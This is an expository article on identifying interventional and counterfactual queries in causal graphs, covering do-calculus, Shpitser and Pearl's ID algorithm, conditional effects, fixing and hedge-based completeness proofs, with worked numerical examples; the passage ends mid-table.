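# Complete identification of interventional and counterfactual queries in causal graphs, and what it assumes about exogenous noise

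## Causal models, exogenous noise and what it means to identify a query

Causal inference is the study of how to work out causes and effects from data. Its basic difficulty is that data on what happens without an intervention do not by themselves determine what would happen with one. For example, smokers get lung cancer more often than other people. Smoking may cause the cancer, or some people may carry a gene that makes them more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, in which case quitting would not lower their risk. Both explanations can produce exactly the same frequencies, so a bigger survey cannot distinguish them. A researcher needs information beyond these data.

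In the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a researcher uses background knowledge to draw a graph whose arrows mark which variables may directly influence which others. An identification algorithm takes the graph, the available data and a causal question, and either returns a formula that computes the answer from the data or reports failure. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, gave algorithms of this kind and proved them complete, meaning that they fail only where no formula exists. Huang and Valtorta had independently reached some of the same results in 2006. The proofs concern mathematical models in which all the randomness comes from unobserved inputs, called exogenous variables or noise, so the results depend on what one assumes about those inputs.

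Shpitser and Pearl use aspirin to distinguish three kinds of question. The first is how likely someone who took an aspirin after dinner is to have a headache in the morning. This is a question about association, P(headache | aspirin), and the frequencies in a population of similar people answer it. The second is how likely a headache would be if someone still deciding whether to take an aspirin took one. This is a question about the effect of an intervention, P(headache | do(aspirin)), and a randomised experiment would answer it. The answer can differ from the first because whatever usually leads people to take aspirin (they mention its taste, family advice and time pressure) has no bearing on a fresh decision. The third is whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away anyway. This is a counterfactual question, and it is unclear what experiment could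 settle it, since nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it on the same evening.

### The model and its diagram

All three questions have exact answers once somebody specifies a structural causal model. Shpitser and Pearl call it a probabilistic causal model, but the other name has since become standard. It has four parts:

- U, a set of exogenous variables, which nobody can observe or experiment on but which affect everything else.
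- V, a set of observed variables.
- F, a set of functions, one per observed variable, each computing that variable's value from some of the other variables in U and V.
- P(u), a probability distribution over the values u of the exogenous variables.

The functions are deterministic, so if no variable depends on itself through a loop, one can compute every observed variable in order from a value u of the exogenous variables. The probability of an observed event is then the total probability of the values u that produce it.

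*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a dice game to show that observing one variable can change what one should believe about another, even when neither appears in the other's function. The exogenous variables, U1 and U2, are two fair dice. Players see only their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. Six of the 36 possible rolls make the difference zero, so P(Y=0) is 1/6. But if the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y=0 | X=2) is 1.

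The causal diagram has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from one node to another when the first variable appears in the second one's function. A two-headed, or bidirected, edge joins two nodes whose functions use the same exogenous variable. The diagram of the dice game is X ↔ Y. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, since a function may ignore one of its arguments. The assumptions are in the missing edges. If there is no arrow from X to Y, X has no direct influence on Y, and if there is no bidirected edge between them, their functions share no exogenous variable.

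Shpitser and Pearl impose two conditions on the noise. The exogenous variables are mutually independent, so P(u) is the product of the P(u_i), and each of them enters at most two functions. They call an acyclic model that meets both conditions semi-Markovian. The dice game qualifies, since each die enters exactly two functions. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, use a nearly identical convention, in which each unobserved variable has exactly two children. They argue that this is a minor restriction because any model has a projection of this form.

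The term "semi-Markovian" has no single definition, though. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) applies it to models whose exogenous variables may each feed any number of observed ones, and notes that some authors allow at most two. Bareinboim and colleagues go further and allow arbitrary dependence among the exogenous variables. A theorem about "semi-Markovian models" can therefore apply to a broader or narrower class of models, depending on who states it.

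### Interventions, and worlds that share their noise

An intervention do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(u) unchanged. In the diagram, this deletes every edge with an arrowhead into X, including bidirected edges. Suppose someone in the dice game announces the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The function for X becomes "X = 2", the dice roll as before, and P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) is 1/6, whereas P(Y=0 | X=2) is 1.

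The value that Y takes under do(x) when the exogenous variables have the values u is written Y_x(u). With u random, Y_x is a random variable, and its distribution is the effect of the intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(u) over all u for which Y_x(u) = y.

A causal model can be evaluated at the same u under several interventions. Each intervention, or the absence of one, defines a world, and all the worlds share one u. The probability that Y_x = y and Y_x′ = y′ both hold is the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y equals y under do(x) and y′ under do(x′). Shpitser and Pearl represent the aspirin counterfactual this way, with one copy of the model for the actual evening, a second for the evening with the other choice, and the same background causes of the headache in both. Because the copies share these causes, evidence about what did happen bears on what would have happened.

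Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical example in which the three kinds of question get very different answers. A quarter of patients have an unobserved natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients have high blood pressure 95% of the time, and the others never do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The model has four independent exogenous variables, and its diagram is blood pressure → drug → survival, plus a bidirected edge between blood pressure and survival because resistance enters the functions for both.

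Taking the drug is associated with higher survival, but giving it to everyone would lower survival. Among patients who took it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. If an official gave it to everyone, only the 25% who are resistant would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it.

We can also ask what fraction of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it. The values of u that lead to "no drug, died" have total probability 0.483. Among these patients, the drug would have saved only the resistant ones, whose values of u have probability 0.0105, so the answer is 0.0105/0.483, or about 2%. Of the untreated patients who lived, only about 11% would have survived treatment. The doctors were therefore choosing their patients well, which neither of the earlier comparisons could have shown.

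### Reading independence from the diagram

All of those calculations used the complete model, which nobody has in practice. A researcher usually has a diagram and some data. The diagram still constrains the data, and we can find those constraints using d-separation, a rule for deciding whether dependence can travel along a path between two variables.

In a chain such as rain → wet pavement → falls, rain and falls are dependent. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path, so among days when the pavement is equally wet, rain makes no further difference. A path through a collider, where two arrowheads meet, is blocked until one learns the collider's value. For example, two dice are independent and both feed into their sum, U1 → X ← U2, but once the sum is known to be 7, the first die determines the second. Learning about a descendant of the collider also opens the path, and the arrowheads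 of bidirected edges count like any others, as the post *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) explains on the UCLA blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*. Two sets of variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. Shpitser and Pearl can then rely on the theorem that variables d-separated in the diagram of a semi-Markovian model are independent in its distribution, whatever its functions are.

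### Identifiability, and how two models refute it

A query is identifiable from a diagram and some data if any two models that have the diagram and agree on the data also agree on the query. If a query is not identifiable, no method can compute it from the diagram and those data, however large the sample, because at least two models fit both but give different answers.

The diagram is a necessary part of this definition. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without the assumptions it encodes, in almost every model (the exceptions have measure zero) observational data leave some effects of interventions undetermined, and all possible experiments together leave some counterfactuals undetermined.

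In the simple case of a diagram with a single arrow, X → Y, and no shared noise, Y depends on X and on its own noise, which is independent of X. Y therefore has the same distribution among people who happen to have X = x as among people whom an experimenter assigns to x. Hence P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) in every model with this diagram, so the effect is identifiable.

Adding a bidirected edge between X and Y makes the effect of X on Y unidentifiable. This is the smallest graph in which identification fails, and Shpitser and Pearl prove the failure with two models. Both models have one exogenous variable U, a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and both set X = U. In model 1, Y is U xor X, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they are equal. In model 2, Y is always 0. The table lists every possible outcome, where Y_0 and Y_1 are the values of Y under do(X=0) and do(X=1).

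| u | X in both models | Y in both models | Y_0, model 1 | Y_1, model 1 | Y_0, model 2 | Y_1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without intervention, X always equals U, so the xor in model 1 is always 0. In both models, the observed X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the observed Y is always 0. When an experimenter sets X, it no longer depends on U, and in model 1 the two differ half the time. So P(Y=0 | do(x)) is 1/2 in model 1 and 1 in model 2.

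Y = 1 never occurs in the data from this pair, but we can change that by giving Y its own coin in both models. On heads Y is 1, and on tails it follows the old rule. Every combination of X and Y then has probability 1/4 in both models, yet P(Y=0 | do(x)) is 1/4 in model 1 and 1/2 in model 2. Bareinboim and colleagues give another pair. In both of their models Y = 1 for a quarter of the cases with X = 1 and four fifths of those with X = 0, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. In both pairs, the two functions for Y differ only where X departs from the shared noise, which happens only under intervention.

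The same method applies to counterfactuals, with experimental results in place of the data. Suppose a treatment X and recovery Y depend on two independent fair coins, U1 and U2, with X = U1. In one model, the treatment is irrelevant and Y = U2. In the other, Y = U2 for treated patients and 1 − U2 for untreated ones. In both models, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, whether they chose their treatment or an experimenter assigned it. But the probability that a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. No experiments on X and Y would distinguish the two models, even though X and Y share no noise.

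Bareinboim and colleagues point out that logicians have long used a more general form of the idea, called Padoa's method, to study whether some notions determine others. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) stresses that the two models must agree with each other on the data but need not reproduce the data a researcher actually has. Non-identifiability therefore depends on the diagram and the type of data, so a researcher can establish it before collecting any.

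Identifiability means that the diagram and the data determine a unique answer to the query, which does not by itself provide a formula for that answer. Kivva and colleagues compare this to polynomial equations of degree five, whose roots are definite although no general formula in radicals expresses them. In principle, the data could determine an effect that cannot be derived with a given set of rules. This gap does not arise for the effect of an intervention when the full observational distribution is available, and the proof uses an algorithm. Two models are enough to refute identifiability, but establishing it requires deriving an expression that is correct in every model with the diagram, since no number of agreeing models is sufficient.

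## The algorithm that computes intervention effects from observational data

In 1995 Pearl published do-calculus, three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(x) as one that contains only probabilities of observed variables. Each rule applies when a certain d-separation holds in a copy of the diagram with some arrows removed.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Let X, Y, Z and W be sets of variables with no members in common, where X and W may be empty.

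- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes every edge with an arrowhead into X.
- Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes every edge with an arrowhead into X and every arrow out of Z.
- Rule 3 adds or drops an intervention. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after one deletes every edge with an arrowhead into X, and then every edge with an arrowhead into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W.

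Rule 1 applies ordinary d-separation to the graph after an intervention sets X. If a cleaning crew wets the pavement whatever the weather, knowing that it rained no longer helps predict falls, so P(falls | do(wet), rain) = P(falls | do(wet)).

A richer diagram helps with the other two rules. *On Identifying Causal Effects* (Tian and Shpitser, 2009) uses a version of the smoking example from Pearl that adds a third variable, tar in the lungs. Smoking (X) affects lung cancer (Y) only by depositing tar (Z), and the unobserved genotype may influence both X and Y. The diagram is X → Z → Y with X ↔ Y, usually called the front-door graph.

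Under Rule 2, setting Z and observing Z lead to the same prediction of Y if no back-door path from Z to Y is open. Back-door paths are those that start with an arrow into Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes Z's own influence on Y, so any remaining dependence must come through these paths. In the smoking diagram, P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), because the only back-door path from smoking to tar runs through cancer, where two arrowheads meet and block it.

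Rule 3 drops an intervention that makes no difference. For example, P(x | do(z)) = P(x), since putting tar into people's lungs would not change whether they smoke. The rule makes an exception for ancestors of W because observing an effect of Z can give information about Z's causes. A scan that shows tar suggests that the person smokes, and therefore may carry the genotype, but only if the tar got there naturally. Intervening on Z can therefore change the probability of Y given W even if Z has no effect on Y.

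One can derive the effect of smoking on cancer by hand from these rules, but Tian and Shpitser point out that there is no general guidance on which rule to apply next. Someone who fails to find a derivation does not know whether to keep looking.

### Splitting the distribution along shared noise

The main idea behind a systematic procedure came from Jin Tian and Pearl in 2002. A c-component is a set of observed variables that bidirected edges connect to one another, and every diagram divides in exactly one way into c-components that are as large as possible. The smoking diagram has two, {X, Y} and {Z}. Call the components S_1, …, S_k, and write v \ s_i for the values of all the observed variables outside S_i. Then

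P(v) = P(s_1 | do(v \ s_1)) × … × P(s_k | do(v \ s_k)).

The left side is the distribution of the data. Each factor on the right is an intervention effect, the distribution one component would have if an experimenter set every other variable.

The equation depends on the independence of the noise. For fixed values of the shared noise, the probability of the observed values is a product with one term per variable, P(v_i | pa_i, u_i), where pa_i are the values of the variable's observed parents and u_i the values of the shared noise in its function. To get P(v), one multiplies this product by P(u) and sums over u. If the noise variables are independent, P(u) is itself a product. Each shared noise variable corresponds to a bidirected edge, whose two ends belong to the same c-component. One can therefore sort all the terms by component, and no noise variable turns up in two groups. The sum then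 breaks into a product of separate sums, one per component. For the smoking diagram, with U for the genotype, this gives

P(x, z, y) = Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(z | x) P(y | z, u) = P(z | x) × Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(y | z, u).

The factor P(z | x) equals P(z | do(x, y)), and the remaining sum is P(x, y | do(z)), because setting Z removes only the term for Z from the factorization. If noise in one component depended on noise in another, neither P(u) nor the sum would split into separate factors for each component.

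Tian and Pearl also showed how to compute each factor from the data. Their method orders the variables so that causes come before their effects. The factor for a component is then the product, over its members, of P(v_i | all the variables before V_i). In the smoking diagram the order is X, Z, Y, so P(x, y | do(z)) = P(x) P(y | x, z).

Shpitser and Pearl prove this with do-calculus. For each variable V in a component, they eliminate the interventions on variables outside the component. Rule 3 removes those on variables that come after V, and Rule 2 replaces those on earlier variables with observations. Rule 2 applies because an open back-door path from an earlier variable to V would have to consist entirely of bidirected edges, but then that variable would be in V's component, not outside it.

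The factorisation also holds after an intervention do(x), because the altered model is also a causal model, and its diagram is the original with X removed. But removing X can split a component into smaller pieces, and the data do not always determine the factor for a smaller piece. The rest of the algorithm deals with these factors.

Tian built an identification algorithm on this factorisation. In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl simplified it into a complete procedure called ID. According to Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning*, Shpitser and Pearl also showed that do-calculus is complete, as did Huang and Valtorta.

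### The seven lines of ID

ID takes as input the outcome values y, the values x of the variables under intervention, a distribution P and a diagram G. Several of its lines call ID recursively on a simpler problem. Each call checks the lines in order and executes the first one whose condition holds. By the usual convention, a variable counts as one of its own ancestors.

1. If X is empty, return P(y), which one gets by summing P over all the other variables. This needs only ordinary probability.
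2. If G contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, sum them out of P, delete them from G and from the intervention, and call ID on what is left. Rule 3 justifies this, since setting those variables would not affect Y. Nor is anything lost by ignoring them: Shpitser and Pearl describe the descendants of Y as noisy versions of Y.
3. If some variable outside X is no longer an ancestor of Y once the edges into X are gone, add it to the intervention, with any value, and call ID again. Rule 3 applies here too, because such a variable could influence Y only through X. The point of the extra intervention is that it simplifies the diagram.
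4. Delete X from G. If the remainder has several c-components, call ID once for each component S_i to find P(s_i | do(v \ s_i)), multiply the answers, and sum over the variables that are in neither X nor Y. This is the factorisation, which rests on rules 2 and 3 and the chain rule of probability.
5. From here on, the remainder is a single c-component, S. If the whole of G, including X, is also a single c-component, stop and report failure. The next section explains why no other method could succeed.
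6. If S is one of the c-components of G, no bidirected edge connects X to S. Return the product of P(v_i | all the variables before V_i) over the members of S, summed over those that are not in Y. This is the computable factor from the factorisation, with rule 2 turning interventions on earlier variables into observations and rule 3 dropping those on later ones.
7. Otherwise, S lies inside a larger c-component S′ of G. Compute the factor for S′ by the same product. Then call ID on the part of the diagram inside S′, with this factor in place of P and with only those members of X that are in S′ still under intervention. The justification is the same as for line 6.

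Line 7 is the least obvious step. It splits do(x) into two interventions, one on the variables outside S′ and one on those inside. The data determine the result of the first, so ID can compute the resulting distribution and use it as the data for the rest of the problem. This helps because the new diagram is smaller, and variables that influenced Y in the old one may no longer do so.

### The front-door graph, line by line

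In the smoking diagram, with the query P(y | do(x)), lines 1 to 3 do not apply. There is an intervention, every variable is an ancestor of cancer, and tar still influences cancer after one cuts the edges into smoking. Deleting X leaves Z → Y with no bidirected edge, so there are two c-components, and line 4 returns

Σ_z P(z | do(x, y)) × P(y | do(x, z)).

For P(z | do(x, y)), line 2 drops Y because it is not an ancestor of Z. That leaves the diagram X → Z and the distribution P(x, z). Z is the only variable outside the intervention and forms a c-component by itself, so line 6 returns P(z | x).

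For P(y | do(x, z)), lines 1 to 6 do not apply, because Y is part of the larger component {X, Y}. Line 7 computes the factor for that component, P(x) P(y | x, z), with z held constant. It then calls ID on the diagram that contains only X and Y. The arrows from smoking to cancer ran through tar, so all that remains is X ↔ Y. Smoking is no longer an ancestor of cancer, and line 2 sums it out. No intervention is left, so line 1 returns Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z). Here x′ runs over both smokers and non-smokers, whereas x is the value that the experimenter sets. Together the two branches give the front-door formula:

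P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z).

If smoking also had a direct arrow to cancer, the diagram after line 7 would be the two-variable graph from the previous section, X → Y with X ↔ Y. Line 2 could not drop X, and line 5 would return failure.

To put in numbers, suppose that half of a population smokes and that tar builds up in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The probabilities of cancer are:

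| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tar | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The last column is the inner sum of the formula, which weights smokers and non-smokers by their shares of the whole population, 0.5 each. This gives P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 and P(y=1 | do(x=0)) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. Conditioning on smoking instead gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 for smokers and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 for non-smokers. The cancer rate is therefore 44 percentage points higher among smokers, but smoking causes only 24 of those points. The other 20 are the gap between smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar. The diagram has no arrow from smoking to cancer, so that gap must come from the genotype.

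We can check the answer in a model that produces these frequencies, where half of the population carries the gene and the carriers are exactly the people who smoke. The columns of the table are then the cancer rates of non-carriers and carriers. If everyone had to smoke, 80% of both groups would have tar, so 62% of carriers and 42% of non-carriers would get cancer, an average of 52%. Other models fit the same diagram and frequencies with a weaker link between gene and smoking, and the formula is right in those too.

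The same seven lines also produce the back-door adjustment formula. Consider the graph W → X → Y with W ↔ Y, where W is, for example, a person's age. Line 3 adds W to the intervention, since age affects Y only through X. Line 7 then computes P(w) P(y | w, x), the factor for {W, Y}, line 2 sums out W, and line 1 returns Σ_w P(w) P(y | w, x). This amounts to comparing people of the same age and then averaging over the ages in the population.

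### How long a run can be, and how long the formula

Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, worked out which sequences of lines are possible when the effect is identifiable. Lines 3 and 4 each occur at most once in a run. After line 4, a branch can only alternate between lines 2 and 7 until line 1 or line 6 ends it. Each time a branch goes through line 7 and then line 2, each line removes at least one intervened variable, so a branch can do this at most half as many times as there are intervened variables. A run with n observed variables and k branches therefore makes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls, and k is less than n. For the smoking diagram, the bound is 11 calls and the algorithm makes 6.

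The output formula can be much more complicated than the run that produces it. Line 4 writes the outer sum, if there is one. Inner sums arise when line 2 acts on a product that line 7 has built, as with the sum over x′ above. When a branch passes through line 7 a second time, ID has to take conditional probabilities from a distribution that already contains a sum, which produces ratios of sums. Lodato and colleagues describe a family of diagrams in which the output has m nested sums and m − 1 nested ratios, for any m. In other diagrams, whether a ratio appears depends on which valid order of the variables the algorithm is given, although the resulting formulas are equal.

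Tikka and Karvanen give an example in which ID's output fills several lines and includes a fraction with sums over four or five variables, while an equivalent formula has no fraction and omits three of the variables. This matters because a researcher may have poor measurements of a variable that the formula doesn't need. Tikka and Karvanen's version of ID removes unnecessary variables from the diagram at each stage of the recursion.

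ID is complete, and every line of it that leads to a formula rests on the three rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability, so any effect that the observational distribution determines can be derived with them. Kivva and colleagues noticed that nobody had defined completeness of do-calculus without reference to a particular algorithm, and they supplied a definition. Under it, do-calculus is complete for a class of problems if every identifiable effect in the class can be derived by applying a sequence of the three rules and four standard rules of probability (the complement rule, marginalisation, the chain rule and the definition of conditional probability) to the terms of an expression. They prove that do-calculus is complete in this sense when the full observational distribution is available. It can be incomplete when the data are an arbitrary collection of partial distributions, which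 a later section covers.

### Conditional effects

Researchers often want to know the effect of an intervention among people with some known characteristic, such as the effect of smoking on cancer in one age group. The definition is

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x)).

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (originally from 2006), consider a doctor who chooses treatments based on test results. If the doctor gives treatment x_z to patients with results z, the effect of this policy is Σ_z P(y | do(x_z), z) P(z | do(x_z)). A hospital could therefore evaluate the policy from past records, without trying it on anyone, if those conditional effects were identifiable.

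Running ID on P(y, z | do(x)) and dividing by P(z | do(x)) misses some identifiable conditional effects. In the graph X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z, the effect of X on Z is not identifiable, so neither is the joint effect on Y and Z. But once we know Z, X has no further bearing on Y, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | z). Conditioning can also make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. If X and Y both influence Z, and X shares noise with Z, then X has no effect on Y and P(y | do(x)) = P(y). But once we know Z, we can learn something about Y from X, and the amount we learn depends on the effect of X on Z, which the data do not determine.

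Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm for conditional effects, IDC, gets rid of as much of the evidence z as it can before it calls ID. It has two steps:

1. Look for a variable in the evidence to which rule 2 applies, given x and the rest of the evidence. If there is one, move it from the evidence to the intervention and start again.
2. If there is none, run ID on the joint effect on Y and the remaining evidence, and divide the result by its sum over y.

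In X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z, rule 2 applies to Z because deleting the arrow out of Z leaves Y with no edges. The query becomes P(y | do(x, z)). Line 6 of ID returns P(y | x, z), which equals P(y | z) because Z blocks every path from X to Y.

IDC is complete for two reasons. First, moving one variable never prevents the algorithm from moving another, so every order leads to the same, largest possible set of moved variables. Second, once rule 2 applies to none of the remaining evidence, the conditional effect is identifiable only if the joint effect is, so step 2 fails only when the conditional effect is not identifiable. When the effect on the evidence alone, P(z | do(x)), is identifiable, the second claim holds because multiplying the conditional effect by P(z | do(x)) gives the joint effect. When P(z | do(x)) is not identifiable, the proof needs two models with the same observational distribution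 but different conditional effects. Shpitser and Pearl build them by extending such a pair for P(z | do(x)) along an open back-door path from the evidence to Y.

### Fixing one variable at a time

The seven lines mix two tasks, splitting the effect into factors and computing each factor. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, separate them and so reduce ID to a single line:

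P(y | do(x)) = Σ ∏_D P(d | do(v \ d)).

Let Y* consist of Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids X. The product runs over the c-components D of the part of the diagram inside Y*, and the sum runs over the members of Y* that are not in Y. In the smoking diagram, Y* is {Z, Y} and the components are {Z} and {Y}, so this is the formula that line 4 returned. The effect of X on Y is identifiable exactly when every factor in the product is identifiable.

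Richardson and colleagues also prove what researchers had long taken for granted, that if two diagrams with hidden variables reduce to the same diagram with bidirected edges, the same effects are identifiable in both, with the same formulas. For instance, a hidden variable that influences three observed ones becomes three bidirected edges. The algorithm can therefore be used without knowing how many hidden variables there are.

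To compute the factor for D, one starts with P(v) and fixes the variables outside D one by one. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, explains when this is possible. A variable R is fixable if no other variable is both a descendant of R and connected to R by a path of bidirected edges. Fixing R changes the diagram and the distribution together:

- In the diagram, delete every edge with an arrowhead into R.
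- Divide the current distribution by the probability of R given all the remaining variables that are not descendants of R.

Dividing cancels the process that gave R its value and leaves the effects of R intact. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* describes the operation as inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical technique that gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely in their circumstances. The result is a kernel, a family of distributions over the remaining variables with one distribution for each value of the fixed variables. A kernel resembles a conditional distribution, but it generally differs from the result of ordinary conditioning.

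If R has no descendants, fixing R divides by the probability of R given all the other variables, which is the same as summing R out. If all the other variables are descendants of R, fixing R divides by P(r), which is the same as conditioning on R. Shpitser (2020), in *Identification in Causal Models With Hidden Variables*, therefore calls fixing a statistical analogue of intervention that generalises both operations.

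In the smoking diagram, smoking is not fixable at first, because cancer is a descendant of smoking and a bidirected edge connects the two. Tar is fixable. Dividing P(x, z, y) by P(z | x) gives P(x) P(y | x, z), the distribution that line 7 computed. In a population of 1,000, 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers have tar. The smokers with tar get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the non-smokers with tar a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so each group represents 500 people. Of the smokers with tar, 280 have cancer, which becomes 350 after weighting, and the 50 non-smokers with tar and cancer become 250. The total is 600 out of 1,000, which is the 0.6 in the table.

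Fixing tar also deletes the arrow from smoking to tar. Cancer is then no longer a descendant of smoking, so smoking becomes fixable. Because smoking has no descendants left, fixing it sums it out, as in line 2. For the factor of {Z}, fixing cancer sums it out, and then fixing smoking gives P(z | x).

Fixing is an operation on probabilities, and one can carry it out without interpreting the diagram causally. This turns out to be useful for testing diagrams. Richardson and colleagues discuss the diagram X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 with an additional arrow X1 → X3 and a bidirected edge X2 ↔ X4. It implies no conditional independence among the four variables, so the usual tests have nothing to check. But after one fixes X3, X1 and X4 are independent. It follows that the quantity

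Σ_x2 P(x4 | x1, x2, x3) P(x2 | x1)

must be the same for every value of x1. A researcher can check this in observational data, and if it is false, the diagram is wrong.

Smoking becomes fixable only after tar is fixed, but the algorithm never has to go back and try another order, for reasons explained in Shpitser's 2023 paper. A variable is unfixable when it has both a directed path and a bidirected path to the same descendant. Fixing a variable only deletes edges, so it can break such a pair of paths but never create one. A fixable variable therefore stays fixable, and the algorithm can fix any such variable outside D at each step. If at some point none is fixable, no other order would have worked. With n variables, there are at most n factors, each needs at most n fixings, and each fixing needs at most n tests of whether a variable is fixable, so the search takes polynomial time. All the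 orders that succeed lead to the same diagram. They also lead to the same kernel when every combination of values has positive probability, as *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) notes; a later section deals with division by zero.

The polynomial bound applies to deciding whether a formula exists and writing down the steps that produce it. Evaluating the formula can take much longer, because a sum over k binary variables has 2^k terms.

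The search fails immediately on the graph with edges X → Y and X ↔ Y. X is not fixable because a bidirected edge connects it to its descendant Y, and the graph has no third variable whose fixing could remove either edge.

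## Why a failed run shows that the effect cannot be computed

When a run of ID stops at line 5, no method can compute the effect from the diagram and the observational distribution. Shpitser and Pearl proved this by using the part of the diagram where the run stopped to construct two models that share the diagram and the observational distribution but give different values for the effect. ID is therefore complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists.

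### Hedges

A c-forest is a graph in which paths of bidirected edges connect all the variables and no variable has more than one child. The variables without children are its roots, and exactly one directed path leads from each other variable to a root.

A hedge for P(y | do(x)) is a pair of c-forests, F and F′, that consist of variables and edges of the diagram and meet three conditions:

- F′ is a smaller graph inside F, and both have the same roots.
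- F contains at least one member of X, and F′ contains none.
- Every root is in Y or has a directed path to Y that avoids X.

In the graph X → Y with X ↔ Y, F is the whole graph and F′ is Y alone.

A hedge can also have several roots. Suppose a drug (X) may affect blood pressure (Y1) but not headaches (Y2). Stress may influence both who takes the drug and who gets headaches, and a salty diet may influence both headaches and blood pressure. Nobody has measured stress or diet. The diagram has the edges X → Y1, X ↔ Y2 and Y1 ↔ Y2. F is the whole diagram, with roots Y1 and Y2, and F′ consists of Y1, Y2 and the bidirected edge between them. F and F′ form a hedge for P(y1, y2 | do(x)).

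The effect on each outcome alone can be computed, since P(y1 | do(x)) = P(y1 | x) and P(y2 | do(x)) = P(y2). A hospital could therefore work out from its records how many people would have high blood pressure if everyone took the drug, and how many would have headaches, but not how many would have both.

### From line 5 to a hedge

Let G be the diagram in the call that fails, and let S be the part of G outside the intervened set X. The call reached line 5, so every variable in G is an ancestor of the outcomes (otherwise line 2 would have removed it). Every variable in S is still an ancestor of the outcomes when the edges into X are cut (otherwise line 3 would have applied), and S is a single c-component. The algorithm fails at line 5 if G is also a single c-component.

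ID returns the pair G and S, which may not be a hedge yet because a variable can have several children. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how to trim the pair. Deleting every arrow that leaves a member of S turns those members into roots. Each intervened variable then keeps just one of its outgoing arrows. It has at least one because it is an ancestor of the outcomes. The kept arrows must eventually lead into S because the diagram has no loops. The bidirected edges stay in place. The trimmed G is F, and the trimmed S is F′.

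Lines 3 and 4 may have added variables to the intervention by this point, so we have to check that F contains a variable from the original X. Some bidirected edge in G connects S to a variable V outside S. If V could influence Y along a path that avoids the original X, V would belong to the same c-component as S, and line 4 would have included it in S. So V is either in the original X or can reach Y only through it. In the second case, the path from V to S inside G must contain a member of the original X.

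The failure often comes after line 7. Lodato and colleagues show that the call after line 7 always starts with a single c-component, so it fails unless line 2 can remove a variable. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) presents a short form of the whole test, a loop that Tian and Pearl proposed in 2003. For each c-component S that line 4 produces, the loop starts with all the variables, keeps only the ancestors of S, then keeps only the c-component that contains S, and repeats. If the loop ends with S alone, the data determine the factor for S. If it stops shrinking at a larger set, that set and S form a hedge.

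### Two models built from parities

The parity of some binary values is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Shpitser and Pearl use parity to construct a pair of models from any hedge.

In model 1, each bidirected edge in F stands for a fair coin that enters the functions of the two variables it joins. Each variable in F is the parity of its parents and its coins. We can drop bidirected edges until just enough remain to connect F′, and then to connect the rest of F to it, which leaves one fewer coin than variables.

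Model 2 has the same coins and functions, except that the functions for variables in F′ use no inputs from outside F′. The published proof states this only for parents, but the argument also requires it for coins shared with variables outside F′. For example, in the pair of models for X → Y with shared noise, the second function for Y was the constant 0, which depends on neither X nor the coin.

In the drug example, let U1 be the coin for stress and U2 the coin for diet. In both models, X = U1. In model 1, Y1 is the parity of X and U2, and Y2 is the parity of U1 and U2. In model 2, Y1 and Y2 both equal U2. The table lists the four equally likely tosses, and its last two columns show the outcomes when an experimenter sets X to 0.

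| U1, U2 | X | Y1, Y2 in model 1 | Y1, Y2 in model 2 | Model 1 under do(X=0) | Model 2 under do(X=0) |
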